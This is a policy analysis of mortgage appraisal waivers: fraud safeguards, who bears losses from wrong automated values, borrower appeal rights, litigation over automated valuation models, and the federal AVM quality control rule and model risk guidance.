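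It is unclear whether the resubmission message still exists. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Potential Red Flag Messages* (2026), dated November 13, lists five messages, and none is about the number of submissions. Four are about whether the borrower will really live in the home. The fifth warns that an appraisal may be too high, so it cannot appear on a loan that has no appraisal. Fannie Mae may have dropped the resubmission message, or moved that control somewhere less visible to the people it is meant to catch. Keeping the control secret would be reasonable, but outsiders could not then judge how well it works.

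Radke also told Peck that Fannie Mae tests its models, audits its procedures and regularly reviews loans and values after it buys the loans. A later review can use information that did not exist at closing, such as the next sale price. But it cannot recover money the borrower has already spent, so much of its value is in deterring fraud. If a loan officer earns $3,000 from a loan that should have failed, and reviewers catch one such loan in 50, the penalty has to cost the loan officer more than $150,000 to make the fraud unprofitable.

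Losing the right to work in the industry could easily cost that much. Martinez (2026) reports in *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks* that by early September 2026 the FHFA had barred 51 people that year from working with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, already the most in any calendar year. Sinnock (2026) reports in *FHFA requests power to pursue fraud more directly* that the agency has also asked Congress for stronger powers to take enforcement action and refer cases. Neither development is strong evidence about the effect of waivers. A record number of bans could reflect more fraud or more effort to find it.

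Property data collectors undergo background checks, and software can stamp each of their photographs with its location. Both measures address a known weakness of inspections, which is that inspectors can falsify them. Inside Mortgage Finance's *OIG Slams FHFA's Oversight of GSEs' Pre-Foreclosure Reports* describes an audit in which the FHFA's Inspector General found potential fraud in inspection reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had ordered on homes nearing foreclosure. A location stamp makes it harder to write a report without visiting the home. It does less to stop a collector who visits but photographs only the good rooms, and neither safeguard applies to plain waivers, which involve no collector.

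The newest defense looks for patterns across many loans. In May 2025 Fannie Mae (2025) announced an AI-powered Crime Detection Unit that uses software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to search "millions of datasets" for suspicious activity and trigger investigations. The software could be much better than an appraiser at finding organized fraud, because an appraiser sees one house at a time and may not know that the same seller, broker and group of buyers have been involved in 20 other sales. It would be much less useful against the owner with the rotten floors, whose loan isn't part of a larger pattern.

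Fannie Mae predicted that the unit would save millions of dollars in fraud losses, but the announcement gave no detection or false-alarm rates. Because fraud is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 200 of 100,000 loans involve fraud, and the software flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 180 fraudulent loans and 998 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. People still have to investigate each flagged loan, and checking a suspicious value may mean sending someone to look at the house.

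In *Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake-document risk*, Lee (2026) uses a case from earlier this decade to point out how much easier AI has made it to forge documents. The obvious targets are payslips, bank statements and gift letters, which matter whether or not the loan has an appraisal. Altered photographs could matter more for valuation, because a desktop appraiser relies on pictures that someone else took, as would any future system that let owners scan their own homes. There seems to be no public evidence yet on how often forged property images reach lenders.

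Researchers could roughly gauge whether waivers attract fraud using data the companies already publish. Borrowers who never intended to pay tend to stop paying within the first few months, so a study could compare very early defaults on loans with and without waivers, especially for purchases above 80% LTV. Freddie Mac's study compared all serious delinquencies, most of which have nothing to do with fraud. Early defaults would be a better sign of straw buyers, but comparing them would not detect borrowers who inflate a home's value, take out the extra cash and make every payment on time.

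## Who answers for a wrong value when no appraiser signed it?

Suppose a lender accepts a value of $400,000 for a home worth $350,000, and no one notices the mistake until the borrower defaults. Someone has to absorb the loss, someone may have to explain the value, and the borrower may ask why there was no chance to object. An appraisal waiver changes who answers for the loss, the explanation and the borrower's objection, and a loan can lose one of these protections while keeping the others.

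| | With an appraisal | With a waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person to blame | The appraiser who signed the report | No one signs the value |
| Record of reasons | The report and the appraiser's file | Held inside Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac |
| Right of appeal | Reconsideration of value | None afterward, though the borrower can ask for an appraisal beforehand |
| Party that pays | The lender, if its promise was false; otherwise the company, insurers and investors | Usually the company, insurers and investors |

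### What an appraiser's signature adds

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have typically required appraisers to be licensed or certified by the state where the home is and to follow that state's standards. In practice, these are the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), which the Appraisal Foundation publishes. The appraiser signs a statement that they have no interest in the property and that their fee does not depend on the value they report. They must also keep the data and reasoning behind the value on file for at least five years.

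If an appraiser reached $400,000 by ignoring two cheaper sales on the same street, a reviewer can tell from the file. Anyone can complain to the state board, which can order training, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the license. Getting compensation usually requires a lawsuit, and many appraisers carry liability insurance because lenders and management companies require it.

Researchers have also used these records. Eriksen and colleagues relied on the sales and adjustments listed in the reports to show that appraisers weight comparable sales toward the contract price. No outsider could do the same study of waivers, since the two companies publish neither the model's estimate nor the reason for accepting a value. Only the company and its supervisor can see its internal records, though these may be better than an appraiser's, because a company that saves the inputs and the version of the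 model can repeat the calculation exactly.

One appraisal can put several parties in court. Inman (2025) describes a duplex that the appraiser Maksym Mykhailyna valued at $640,000 in 2021, $220,000 less than an appraisal the year before. The Justice Department sued him, alleging that he undervalued it because the owner was Black, and the owner filed her own complaint. Both suits also name the lender, Rocket Mortgage, and its appraisal management company, Solidifi. Mykhailyna denies the claims. *Appraisal Bias Allegations Moving Forward Under Fair Housing Act* (Appraisal Institute, 2025) reports that a federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the lender and the management company had to defend themselves too.

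Some lawsuits also allege inflated values. Mortgage Professional America's *Mortgage investor claims Cushman & Wakefield inflated appraisals on 25 loans* reports that the investor StanCorp accuses the firm's appraisers of negligence and of breaching USPAP's rules on inspecting properties and verifying data. The dispute concerns income-producing properties, and no court has decided it.

Winning a lawsuit over an appraisal is much harder than finding someone to sue. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Lender Facing Loss After Setback in Appraisal Lawsuit* describes a case in which an appraisal company failed to note that improvements to a refinanced property encroached on the neighbor's land, but the lender could not make the company cover its losses. In American Banker's *Appraisal bias suit that sparked policy changes is dismissed*, a mortgage lawyer who was not involved in the case calls bias suits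 "difficult to prove". So having a named appraiser is much more useful for getting an explanation or disciplinary action than for recovering money.

### What the lender stops promising

A waiver releases the lender from its promises about the home's value, condition and marketability, but the FHFA Office of Inspector General described limits to this release in 2018. The lender still vouches for its data, and it should not use a waiver offer if the sales contract calls for major repairs, a disaster has recently hit the area, the property is contaminated, or physical damage is apparent or disclosed. Whether the lender answers for the $50,000 error therefore depends on what caused it.

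| Why the home is worth only $350,000 | Does the waiver release the lender? |
| --- | --- |
| The buyer overpaid and the model accepted the price | Yes |
| A hidden leak that nobody told the lender about | Yes |
| Storm damage that the lender knew about | No |
| False data that the lender entered | No |

The lender's remaining promises may be hard to enforce. An appraiser's report would normally include photographs of the storm damage, but a plain waiver leaves no inspection record. Fannie Mae would have to find other evidence of what the lender knew, such as an email from the estate agent. If it finds none, a lender that should have paid for the loss may not have to.

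Lenders also promise less than they used to for reasons other than waivers. In 2012 the FHFA announced a new framework that gave lenders more certainty about when they might have to buy back a loan. The Inspector General said this could shift some risk to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Fannie Mae has also released lenders from the promise on value when its software gives an appraisal a low enough risk score, though the appraiser still answers for the report and the lender for the description of the property. A waiver goes further and also releases the lender from its promise on the home's condition.

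A lender's promise to buy back bad loans also protects the buyer only if the lender has the money to keep it. Many of the companies that sold bad loans before 2008 went bankrupt and could not buy them back.

### Where the loss falls

The buyer loses first, having paid $50,000 too much. The seller normally keeps the excess unless there was fraud. If the buyer keeps paying the mortgage and stays for decades, nobody else may ever notice the error.

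If the buyer defaults, the loss depends on the size of the loan and how house prices have changed. The losses in the next table include an assumed $35,000 in selling costs and missed payments. The 80% loan has no mortgage insurance, and the insurer on the 90% loan covers losses up to 25% of the loan, or $90,000. The final column shows how much smaller the loss would have been if the home had really been worth $400,000.

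| Loan | Fall in prices | Total loss | Insurer's share | Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's share | Part due to overvaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% LTV, $320,000 | 10% | $40,000 | None | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 80% LTV, $320,000 | 30% | $110,000 | None | $110,000 | $35,000 |
| 90% LTV, $360,000 | 10% | $80,000 | $80,000 | None | $45,000 |
| 90% LTV, $360,000 | 30% | $150,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |

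Raising the limit on purchase waivers from 80% to 90% therefore exposes Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac less than one would expect from the larger loans, because the private insurer pays for the overvaluation in a mild downturn. In a severe downturn, the insurer's payout reaches its cap, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bears all of the extra loss from the wrong value.

The companies pass on part of their share through credit risk transfers. Investors buy notes tied to a large pool of mortgages, and if the pool loses enough money, the company does not have to repay the notes in full. Karamon and McManus list these investors and the mortgage insurers among those who gain when waived loans default less often. The same parties lose if the model accepts bad values. The investors receive interest for taking the risk. They can see which loans had waivers, but not how close each value was to the model's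 limit.

Taxpayers are the last to bear the loss from a wrong value. After 2008 the Treasury put about $191 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though the companies have since paid it more than that in dividends. The concern for taxpayers is that one model accepts values on hundreds of thousands of loans, so a flaw in it could affect all of them at once. A careless appraiser affects only the homes they visit, and one overvalued home will never lead to a rescue.

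### Does the model's owner have better incentives?

Defenders of waivers have a good argument that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac answer for the value, since each chooses its own model, decides how much error to tolerate, and guarantees the resulting loans. If the model values a home too high, the company cannot blame an appraiser or send the loan back to the lender. It also sees how millions of loans turn out and can correct the model, whereas an appraiser may never learn that a home later sold for much less.

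Under the older arrangement, the party that paid for a wrong value often had little control over it. The lender vouched for the value but was not supposed to influence the appraiser, and the appraiser could do poor work for years without paying for a single default. On this view, releasing the lender shifts the loss from a wrong value to the party that decides the value.

This argument is fairly persuasive for loans at 80% LTV or less without mortgage insurance, but weaker for the newer purchase waivers, because private insurers cover the first part of the loss. In the table's example of a 90% loan and a 10% fall in prices, the company that chose the model pays none of the extra $45,000. It still has some reason to care, since insurers that lose money will raise premiums or demand appraisals, but those responses could take years. Competition for lenders' business, which worried Pinto, also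 gives each company a reason to approve more waivers now.

The release also weakens the incentive for the lender, the party closest to the house, to look for problems. A loan officer could learn from an estate agent that the basement floods, but has little reason to ask if the lender is no longer responsible for the home's condition. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could keep more of that incentive if they released lenders from the promise on value, which the model tests, but held them to at least part of the promise on condition, about which the model has much less information.

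Neither arrangement compensates the buyer. When a lender buys back a loan on an overvalued home, it pays Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, and the buyer still owes the same debt.

### What a borrower can see and contest

Federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to give applicants a copy of any appraisal or other written valuation developed for a first mortgage on a home, normally at least three business days before closing. A written AVM report counts as a valuation. But if Fannie Mae's system merely accepts the value the lender submitted, the lender may have no separate estimate to give the borrower. A property data report contains no opinion of value, so the borrower may have no right to a copy of it either.

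A borrower who disagrees with an appraisal can ask for a reconsideration of value. Suppose an appraiser values a home at $370,000 when the contract price is $400,000. The borrower can point out a wrong bedroom count or a similar sale at $405,000 that the appraiser missed. The lender checks the request and passes it to the appraiser, who either corrects the report or explains why the value stands.

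In July 2024 the federal banking agencies published guidance that encouraged lenders to set up such processes, partly in response to evidence of racial bias in appraisals. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted their own requirements and told lenders to explain the process both when the borrower applied and when the appraisal arrived.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loosened their requirements for reconsideration of value in 2025, according to American Banker's *Fannie, Freddie update reconsideration of value rules*. Lenders now have to explain the process only when they deliver the appraisal, and keep records only of the outcome, not of how the request began. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for the government, had canceled its own process that March.

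Moving the notice may help borrowers who get an appraisal, because they learn about the process when they need it. But borrowers who get a waiver may now never hear of it. Having fewer records of how requests began will also make it harder to check whether lenders handled them fairly.

Fannie Mae also stopped using the term "appraisal waiver" in its guide that year. It said having two names for the same thing caused confusion and "undermines product promotion". The remaining term, "value acceptance", makes it less obvious to a borrower that nobody has appraised the home.

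Waivers do not seem to have an equivalent of reconsideration. The appraisal that follows a rejected value works as a kind of appeal, but if the system accepts the value, the borrower has no report to correct. Borrowers can avoid this by asking for an appraisal at the start, but only if they know they have that choice. The Inspector General listed a borrower's choice to get an appraisal among the reasons a lender might turn down a waiver offer, and an FHFA official said that some borrowers' preference for full appraisals helped explain why lenders used so few offers at first.

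Even with an appraisal, the right to appeal does little to correct overvaluation. Buyers and owners usually complain when a low value threatens their loan, and the buyer of the $350,000 home has no such reason to complain about an appraisal of $400,000. The copy of the report may help that buyer more, because they might notice that it describes a bathroom the house doesn't have.

The courts have also been reluctant to compensate borrowers for the loss of an independent valuation alone. Rocket Mortgage had given appraisers the owners' own estimates of what their homes were worth when they refinanced, and a class of West Virginia borrowers won $10 million for being deprived of independent appraisals. Bloomberg Law's *Rocket Mortgage Gets $10 Million Win Tossed in Appraisal Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a divided federal appeals court threw out the judgment in January 2025 because not all of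 the borrowers had shown concrete harm from the practice. Borrowers whose appraisals were waived would probably face the same difficulty. An owner who refinanced on an inflated value received a larger loan than they should have, which is hard to present as an injury.

### Lawsuits over automated values

The best-known American ruling on an automated home value is Patel v. Zillow, which the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals decided in 2019. Vipul Patel had listed his home for $1.495 million, while Zillow's website showed a Zestimate of $1,333,350, about 11% less. He believed the estimate was scaring buyers away. He and other owners asked Zillow to raise their estimates or remove them, and sued when it refused. They argued that Zillow was appraising homes without a license and misleading consumers.

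The plaintiffs lost on both claims. Illinois treats unlicensed appraisal as a crime, and a state agency can impose fines of up to $25,000 per violation, so the court saw no need to let private individuals enforce the licensing law. It did not decide whether an automated valuation model's estimate counts as an appraisal, although the trial judge had ruled that it does not. On the second claim, the court held that the consumer law covers deceptive statements of fact and that a Zestimate is an opinion, labeled as an estimate.

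The court also argued that changing estimates on request would make them less accurate as a group. In the earlier example of five homes, removing the two estimates that were too low would raise the average error from +1.2% to +7.3%. This is a strong argument against letting owners delete estimates they dislike. It is much weaker against letting them correct facts, because an owner who proves that the recorded floor area is wrong improves the estimate. A fair appeal process would therefore ask for evidence about the house or the comparable sales, as reconsideration of value does.

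Other courts have followed the same reasoning. Goldman's blog post *Another Failed Legal Challenge to Zillow's Zestimate* describes a 2019 New Jersey case in which fraud and product disparagement claims failed partly because Zestimates are opinions. The plaintiff also brought antitrust claims because Zillow displayed its estimates less prominently for some properties. Wichert (2021), in *3rd Circ. Opens Door To Reviving Zillow Antitrust Claims*, reports that an appeals court agreed with the dismissal of those claims but said the plaintiff should have had another chance to make its case. In 2022 a federal court in Connecticut rejected an estate agent's claim that Zestimates were false advertising. Advertising Law Updates' *Is a "Zestimate" an Advertising Claim?* explains that she had alleged only that the estimate differed from her own.

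These rulings concern a free website, so they may not protect every automated value. Law360's *Consumer Fraud Takeaways from 7th Circuit 'Zestimates' Ruling* points out that the line between fact and opinion is less clear when the speaker intends a buyer to rely on an opinion as fact. A value that a lender gave a borrower to justify a loan would be closer to that situation. But a borrower with a waiver usually receives no estimate from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, so there may be no statement to challenge. No US court seems to have made a model's owner compensate a mortgage borrower for a wrong value.

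Shareholders have done much better than homeowners. They only have to prove that a company misled them about its pricing or its business, not that any particular home was valued wrongly. Opendoor's investors alleged that the company had promoted its pricing technology as powerful AI while relying on a more manual process, according to Real Estate News' *Opendoor makes $39M deal to settle lawsuit over pricing tech* (2025). Opendoor denied wrongdoing but agreed to settle for $39 million. Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor's $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026) reports that a judge approved the settlement in January 2026.

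Zillow fought its own investors for longer. It lost an appeal against the class action in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping*, 2025), then appealed to the Supreme Court. Zillow argued that it had not directly contradicted its earlier optimistic statements when it later admitted that its algorithm could not forecast prices accurately in a volatile market (Real Estate News, 2026). On October 5, the justices refused to hear the case (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, Supreme Court docket, 2026). Zillow settled for $212.5 million the same month.

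### Fannie Mae's rules for lenders that use AI

Fannie Mae has tried to assign responsibility for lenders' AI in advance, through its contracts. Its April 8 letter, *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), binds any lender that uses AI or machine learning to make single-family loans that Fannie Mae buys or guarantees, as well as the companies that collect payments on those loans. The requirements took effect on August 6 and build on similar ones from Freddie Mac, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*. Freddie Mac announced its rules in December 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Freddie Mac issues guidelines for AI use by mortgage companies* (2025). Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* lists an October 21 update to the April letter.

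Under the April version, a lender must have policies for developing, using and maintaining AI systems and for measuring their risks. It must share those policies with the staff concerned and name one or more owners who review them at least once a year. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender must promptly disclose what types of AI it uses, how and why, and what safeguards it has.

The lender is also responsible for its vendors. It must hold their use of AI to controls "no less protective" than its own, so it cannot defend a bad system by saying that another company built it. Barilone's *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You* (2026) makes the same point to companies that collect mortgage payments. National Mortgage Professional's *AI Vendor Audits* (2026) argues that lenders can no longer rely only on a vendor's SOC 2 report, a standard outside review of security and related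 controls, and need to audit the AI itself.

Suppose a lender uses a vendor's AI tool for a refinance, and it suggests a value of $400,000 for a home worth $350,000. The lender must have a policy covering the tool and someone who owns that policy, but that person does not sign individual values. The April letter does not require a record of the reasons for each value, and it gives the borrower no right to an explanation or an appeal. If Fannie Mae's system then accepts $400,000 and the lender uses the waiver, the lender is normally released from its promise on the value, even if its AI policy is poor.

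The April letter also lets lenders base their risk management on their own tolerance for risk. That makes sense when the lender bears the risk, but a waiver shifts most of the risk of overvaluation to others, so a lender could reasonably decide to tolerate a lot of it.

Fannie Mae owns the model that determines whether to waive the appraisal, so rules for lenders do not apply to it. According to National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking*, a 2022 FHFA bulletin covers how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac manage the risks of their own AI, including data quality, monitoring and explainability. Fannie Mae therefore answers to the FHFA, its supervisor, for the waiver model, and borrowers have to rely on the FHFA to examine it properly.

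## What have regulators put in the appraiser's place?

The law regulates appraisers as individuals, through state licenses and professional standards. When a company instead uses a model to confirm a home's value, federal rules regulate the company. It must have controls on the model, but regulators let it design most of them.

Appraiser licensing dates from 1989, when Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA) in response to the savings and loan crisis. Hundreds of lenders had failed, and bad appraisals had contributed to some of the losses. The law requires federally regulated lenders to use state-licensed or certified appraisers for many real estate loans, but it lets regulators exempt smaller ones.

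### Loans that need only an evaluation

In November 2018 the banking regulators proposed raising the appraisal threshold for home loans from $250,000 to $400,000. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Propose Raising Residential Real Estate Appraisal Threshold to $400K* (2018), bankers and others had complained about the time and cost of appraisals. The increase took effect in 2019. The threshold applies to the loan amount, not the home's price, so a buyer who puts 20% down can get a bank loan for a $500,000 home without an appraisal.

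The bank must still get an evaluation, which is an estimate of the home's market value. An evaluation is less detailed and cheaper than an appraisal, and it doesn't have to come from a licensed or certified appraiser. For a $320,000 loan on the $400,000 home, a bank employee could run an AVM, compare the estimate with a few recent sales and write up the result. Unlike a waiver, an evaluation gives the bank a separate opinion of value to keep on file.

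The threshold mainly affects loans that banks keep. A separate exemption covers loans that qualify for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, whose own rules determine whether those loans need an appraisal. That is why a bank can use a waiver on a $700,000 loan.

Appraisers have long objected to evaluations. The Appraisal Institute and four other groups complain in *Modernizing Mortgage Valuation Practices Consistent with Safety, Soundness, and Consumer Protection* (2026), a letter to the banking regulators, that evaluations have no official standards and that the people who prepare them often work for an institution with a stake in the loan. The first complaint is overstated, because regulators require evaluations to be consistent with safe and sound banking and have had guidelines for them since 2010. But an examiner can normally criticize only the bank, and no licensing board can stop a careless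 evaluator from doing the same job at another bank.

The letter also points out that in most states, a licensed appraiser who prepares an evaluation has to follow the full professional standards (USPAP), while an unlicensed competitor does not. The groups would prefer to abolish evaluations, but as a fallback they ask regulators to exempt appraisers from USPAP for this work. The exemption would probably bring more skilled people into evaluations, but they would not have to follow the standards that the groups say protect the public.

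### Which uses of a model the AVM rule covers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told regulators to write quality standards for the AVMs used in mortgage lending. They proposed a rule in June 2023, received about 50 comments, and published a nearly identical final version in August 2024. The rule took effect on October 1, 2025, about 15 years after Congress asked for it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Mortgage Originators And Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025).

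Six agencies issued the rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*: the FHFA, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the credit union regulator and three bank regulators. The bank regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The rule applies to mortgage lenders and companies that package mortgages for investors. Whether it covers a model depends on what the model is used for.

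| Use of the AVM | Covered? | Who needs the controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether to waive an appraisal | Yes | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac |
| Preparing an evaluation | Yes | The lender |
| Changing a loan's terms or cutting a home equity credit line | Yes | The lender or the company that owns the loan |
| Reviewing a finished appraisal | No | |
| Helping an appraiser prepare an appraisal | No | |
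| Monitoring loans already made | No | |
| Valuing a vacation home | No | |

The rule covers appraisal waivers, although it excludes models that only verify a value someone has already determined. A waiver seems to fit that exclusion, because the lender submits a value and Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's model tests it. The agencies reasoned that a lender that passes on a contract price or an estimate has not determined what the home is worth, so the model does that. The two companies therefore need the controls, and the lender does not have to check their models. Commenters pointed out that the companies treat their data and tests as proprietary, so a lender could hardly check the models anyway.

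One commenter wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to give borrowers any valuation used to support an appraisal waiver. The six agencies replied that this was outside the scope of the rule.

The agencies excluded appraisers' own use of AVMs from the rule because an appraiser must be able to support a value without relying on the model. They excluded AVMs used to review appraisals because the appraisal determines the value and the review is a separate check on it. The second exclusion is harder to defend, because a review model that overestimates values will pass inflated appraisals. Some commenters also wanted reviews covered so that lenders would catch discriminatory appraisals.

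The rule excludes vacation homes because the statute covers only a consumer's principal dwelling. In 2018 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both allowed waivers on second homes, so some waiver decisions fall outside the rule. This gap may matter little if the companies use the same models for all homes.

### Confidence in the estimates

The first of the rule's five standards requires a company to design its controls to ensure "a high level of confidence" in the model's estimates. The rule sets no maximum error, minimum confidence score or required test.

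Some commenters asked for those things. The agencies answered that lenders differ in size and business, that modeling technology changes quickly, that detailed requirements would cost more, and that the statute does not require them. They also worried that making everyone use AVMs the same way could interfere with appropriate uses.

A single accuracy level for every loan would indeed make little sense, because a low LTV protects a lender from large errors. But regulators could have made the required accuracy depend on the LTV. Suppose a lender lends 90% of an AVM's estimate. If the estimate is more than 11.1% too high, the loan is larger than the home's value. A rule could cap the chance of this at 5%. If errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero, 5% of them are more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so the forecast standard deviation (FSD) could be at most 11.1% divided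 by 1.645, or 6.8%.

| LTV | Overvaluation at which the loan exceeds the home's value | Largest FSD that keeps the chance at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 42.9% | 26.1% |
| 80% | 25.0% | 15.2% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 6.8% |
| 97% | 3.1% | 1.9% |

The median error of Zillow's off-market estimates implies a standard deviation of about 10.4%, so they would pass this test at 80% and fail it at 90%. A real rule would have to use observed error rates, because large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts. It would also need a different calculation for waivers, where the loan depends on the submitted value and the tolerance around the model's estimate. Neither problem seems hard enough to explain why regulators have set no numerical standard.

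### Data manipulation and conflicts of interest

The second standard requires protection against data manipulation. It should cover a loan officer who enters a false floor area, or who keeps resubmitting a loan until the value passes. But the rule does not limit resubmissions or require a company to record them, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can decide how many to tolerate.

The third standard concerns conflicts of interest. The proposal required controls to "avoid" such conflicts. Two commenters pointed out that Congress had written "seek to avoid", and the agencies restored the weaker wording, saying they had left out "seek to" by mistake.

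An appraiser's usual conflict of interest is pressure from someone who wants the sale to close. A model can't be pressured, but the people who choose it may be. Suppose a lender has three AVMs that value a home at $370,000, $385,000 and $405,000. If it tests all three and uses the highest, it can support the $400,000 value it wants for the loan without altering any data. A sensible control would make the lender choose the model before seeing the estimates, but the rule leaves it to the lender to come up with this.

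Internal procedures alone also seem unlikely to stop Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from competing for lenders by approving more appraisal waivers, so an outside supervisor has to watch for that.

### Random testing

The fourth standard requires random sample testing and reviews but doesn't specify a sample size, frequency or benchmark. Suppose 16% of a model's estimates are more than 10% too high. A test on 100 homes would typically put that share between 9% and 23%, while a test on 2,500 would put it between about 15% and 17%. A small lender may not make enough loans in a year to learn much from its own tests.

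The choice of test homes matters as much as the reported error rate. A model like Zillow's uses the asking price when a home is for sale. A lender that tests the model only on those homes could accurately report a median error of about 2%, then use it on refinances, where errors are much larger. One commenter asked for guidance on whether AVMs should use pricing information, but the agencies did not settle the question.

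Several commenters proposed an industry body to set standards and an independent organization to test every model, which would have helped small lenders and made results comparable. The agencies agreed such bodies could be useful and said lenders were free to use them, but did not require anyone to create them.

### Discrimination

The agencies added the fifth standard, compliance with nondiscrimination laws, under a clause in which Congress let them include other appropriate factors. Lenders already had to obey these laws, so the main change is that they now need specific procedures for applying them to AVMs. The agencies accepted that a model might reduce human bias, but pointed out that a biased model could harm many people because it values so many homes.

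Small lenders objected that they had no access to a vendor's data or code and made too few loans to detect a pattern. Some wanted the duty to fall on the vendor instead. The agencies replied that lenders remain responsible for what their vendors do and can ask the vendors for help, though lenders with little bargaining power may not get much.

This standard could also become narrower, because it covers only "applicable" nondiscrimination laws, and those may change. The Appraisal Institute reported in 2026 that the housing department, HUD, had proposed rescinding key parts of its rules on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it. Most concerns about AVMs involve disparate impact, since a model normally does not use the owner's race.

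### Who enforces the rule

The six agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can all enforce the rule against companies within their authority. None of them seems to have announced an enforcement action in the rule's first 14 months. This is weak evidence that examiners aren't checking for compliance, because bank examinations are confidential and supervisors often get problems fixed privately.

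The FHFA is responsible for enforcing the rule at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It also controls both companies as conservator and approved their waiver programs, so a finding that the waiver models had poor controls would reflect badly on the FHFA. Appraisers, by contrast, face discipline from a state board that did not hire them, approve their values or run their business.

### Guidance without penalties

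The agencies declined to write detailed standards for AVMs in 2024, partly because detailed guidance already existed. They pointed to the 2010 appraisal guidelines, which have an appendix on AVMs, and to 2011 guidance on managing model risk in general. On April 17, 2026, the three bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, which the Federal Reserve sent to its examiners in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

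Much of the advice is sensible. A bank should normally validate a model's design and data before using it. Afterward, it should compare the model's output with actual outcomes and check whether its performance worsens as markets change. Banks should also consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions. For an AVM, that would mean comparing estimates with later sale prices and checking whether a second AVM repeats the first one's errors.

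The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism of a model by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. This is the closest equivalent to an appraiser's independent check, but the experts examine the model and not each home. They might discover that it overvalues old houses in general, but they would not find the rotten floors in a particular one.

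Three features limit the new guidance:

- The regulators expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They generally exclude smaller banks, except those with unusually heavy exposure to model risk.
- It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or is unsafe or unsound.
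- It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls.

The second of these may change less than it appears to, because guidance never had the force of law. But banks tend to follow guidance when they expect an examiner to complain if they don't, and the new text removes part of that pressure. The binding AVM rule still applies to banks of every size, but it gives few details, and a small bank that wants to know what counts as adequate testing now has less reason to consult the general guidance on models.

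The guidance excludes newer AI but covers hedonic models and sets of decision trees. It probably doesn't cover a tool that uses a generative model to assess a home's condition from photographs and write an evaluation, although such a tool's errors may be harder to predict. The AVM rule probably covers the tool if it determines the value of a principal dwelling, since the definition includes "any computerized model" used for that purpose.

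None of this guidance governs the waiver models at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The FHFA issued its own guidance on models in 2013 and supplemented it in 2022.

### What reviewers said about waivers

In 2018, the FHFA Office of Inspector General judged that the risks of appraisal waivers were small as the programs were then structured. Almost every condition behind that judgment has since changed.

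| | Early 2018 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Fewer than 1% of loans submitted | 28% of loans in March |
| Highest usual LTV for a purchase waiver | 80% | 90%, or 97% with property data collection |
| Freddie Mac cash-out refinances | Ineligible | Eligible |

The first measure of use counts applications and the second counts loans the companies bought, but the growth is too large for this difference to matter much. The 2018 finding therefore does not show whether today's programs are safe.

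The Inspector General also reported that the Treasury Department supported "limited adoption" of waivers but wanted careful monitoring of automated valuations. The FHFA said it would regularly monitor risk indicators and the share of loans that received waiver offers. If it has kept doing so, it should have eight years of data, which it could use to answer many of the questions outsiders are still studying through loan records.

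In 2021, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Real Estate Appraisals* that most residential mortgages still received appraisals. The report also criticized the procedures for waivers from the Appraisal Subcommittee, a federal body that can temporarily relax the credential requirements for appraisers in places that have too few of them. The GAO wanted those procedures to be clearer, and this criticism was not about Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's models.

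Neither office seems to have published an audit of the waiver models since the programs grew.

### Calabria's objection to the 2024 expansion

Mark Calabria led the FHFA when it allowed more waivers during the pandemic, and he still defends that decision. He told Peck that there were real concerns about sending appraisers into people's homes, that he meant the change to be temporary, and that the agency had set up ways to study the loans. He considered the October 2024 expansion irresponsible because there was no such emergency.

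Calabria's main complaint was that the FHFA, which Congress created to keep Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sound, had instead become "a junior version of HUD", concerned mostly with making mortgages easier to get. He predicted that families would take on too much debt as a result. Peck, who reported the interview, also runs a company that insures appraisers.

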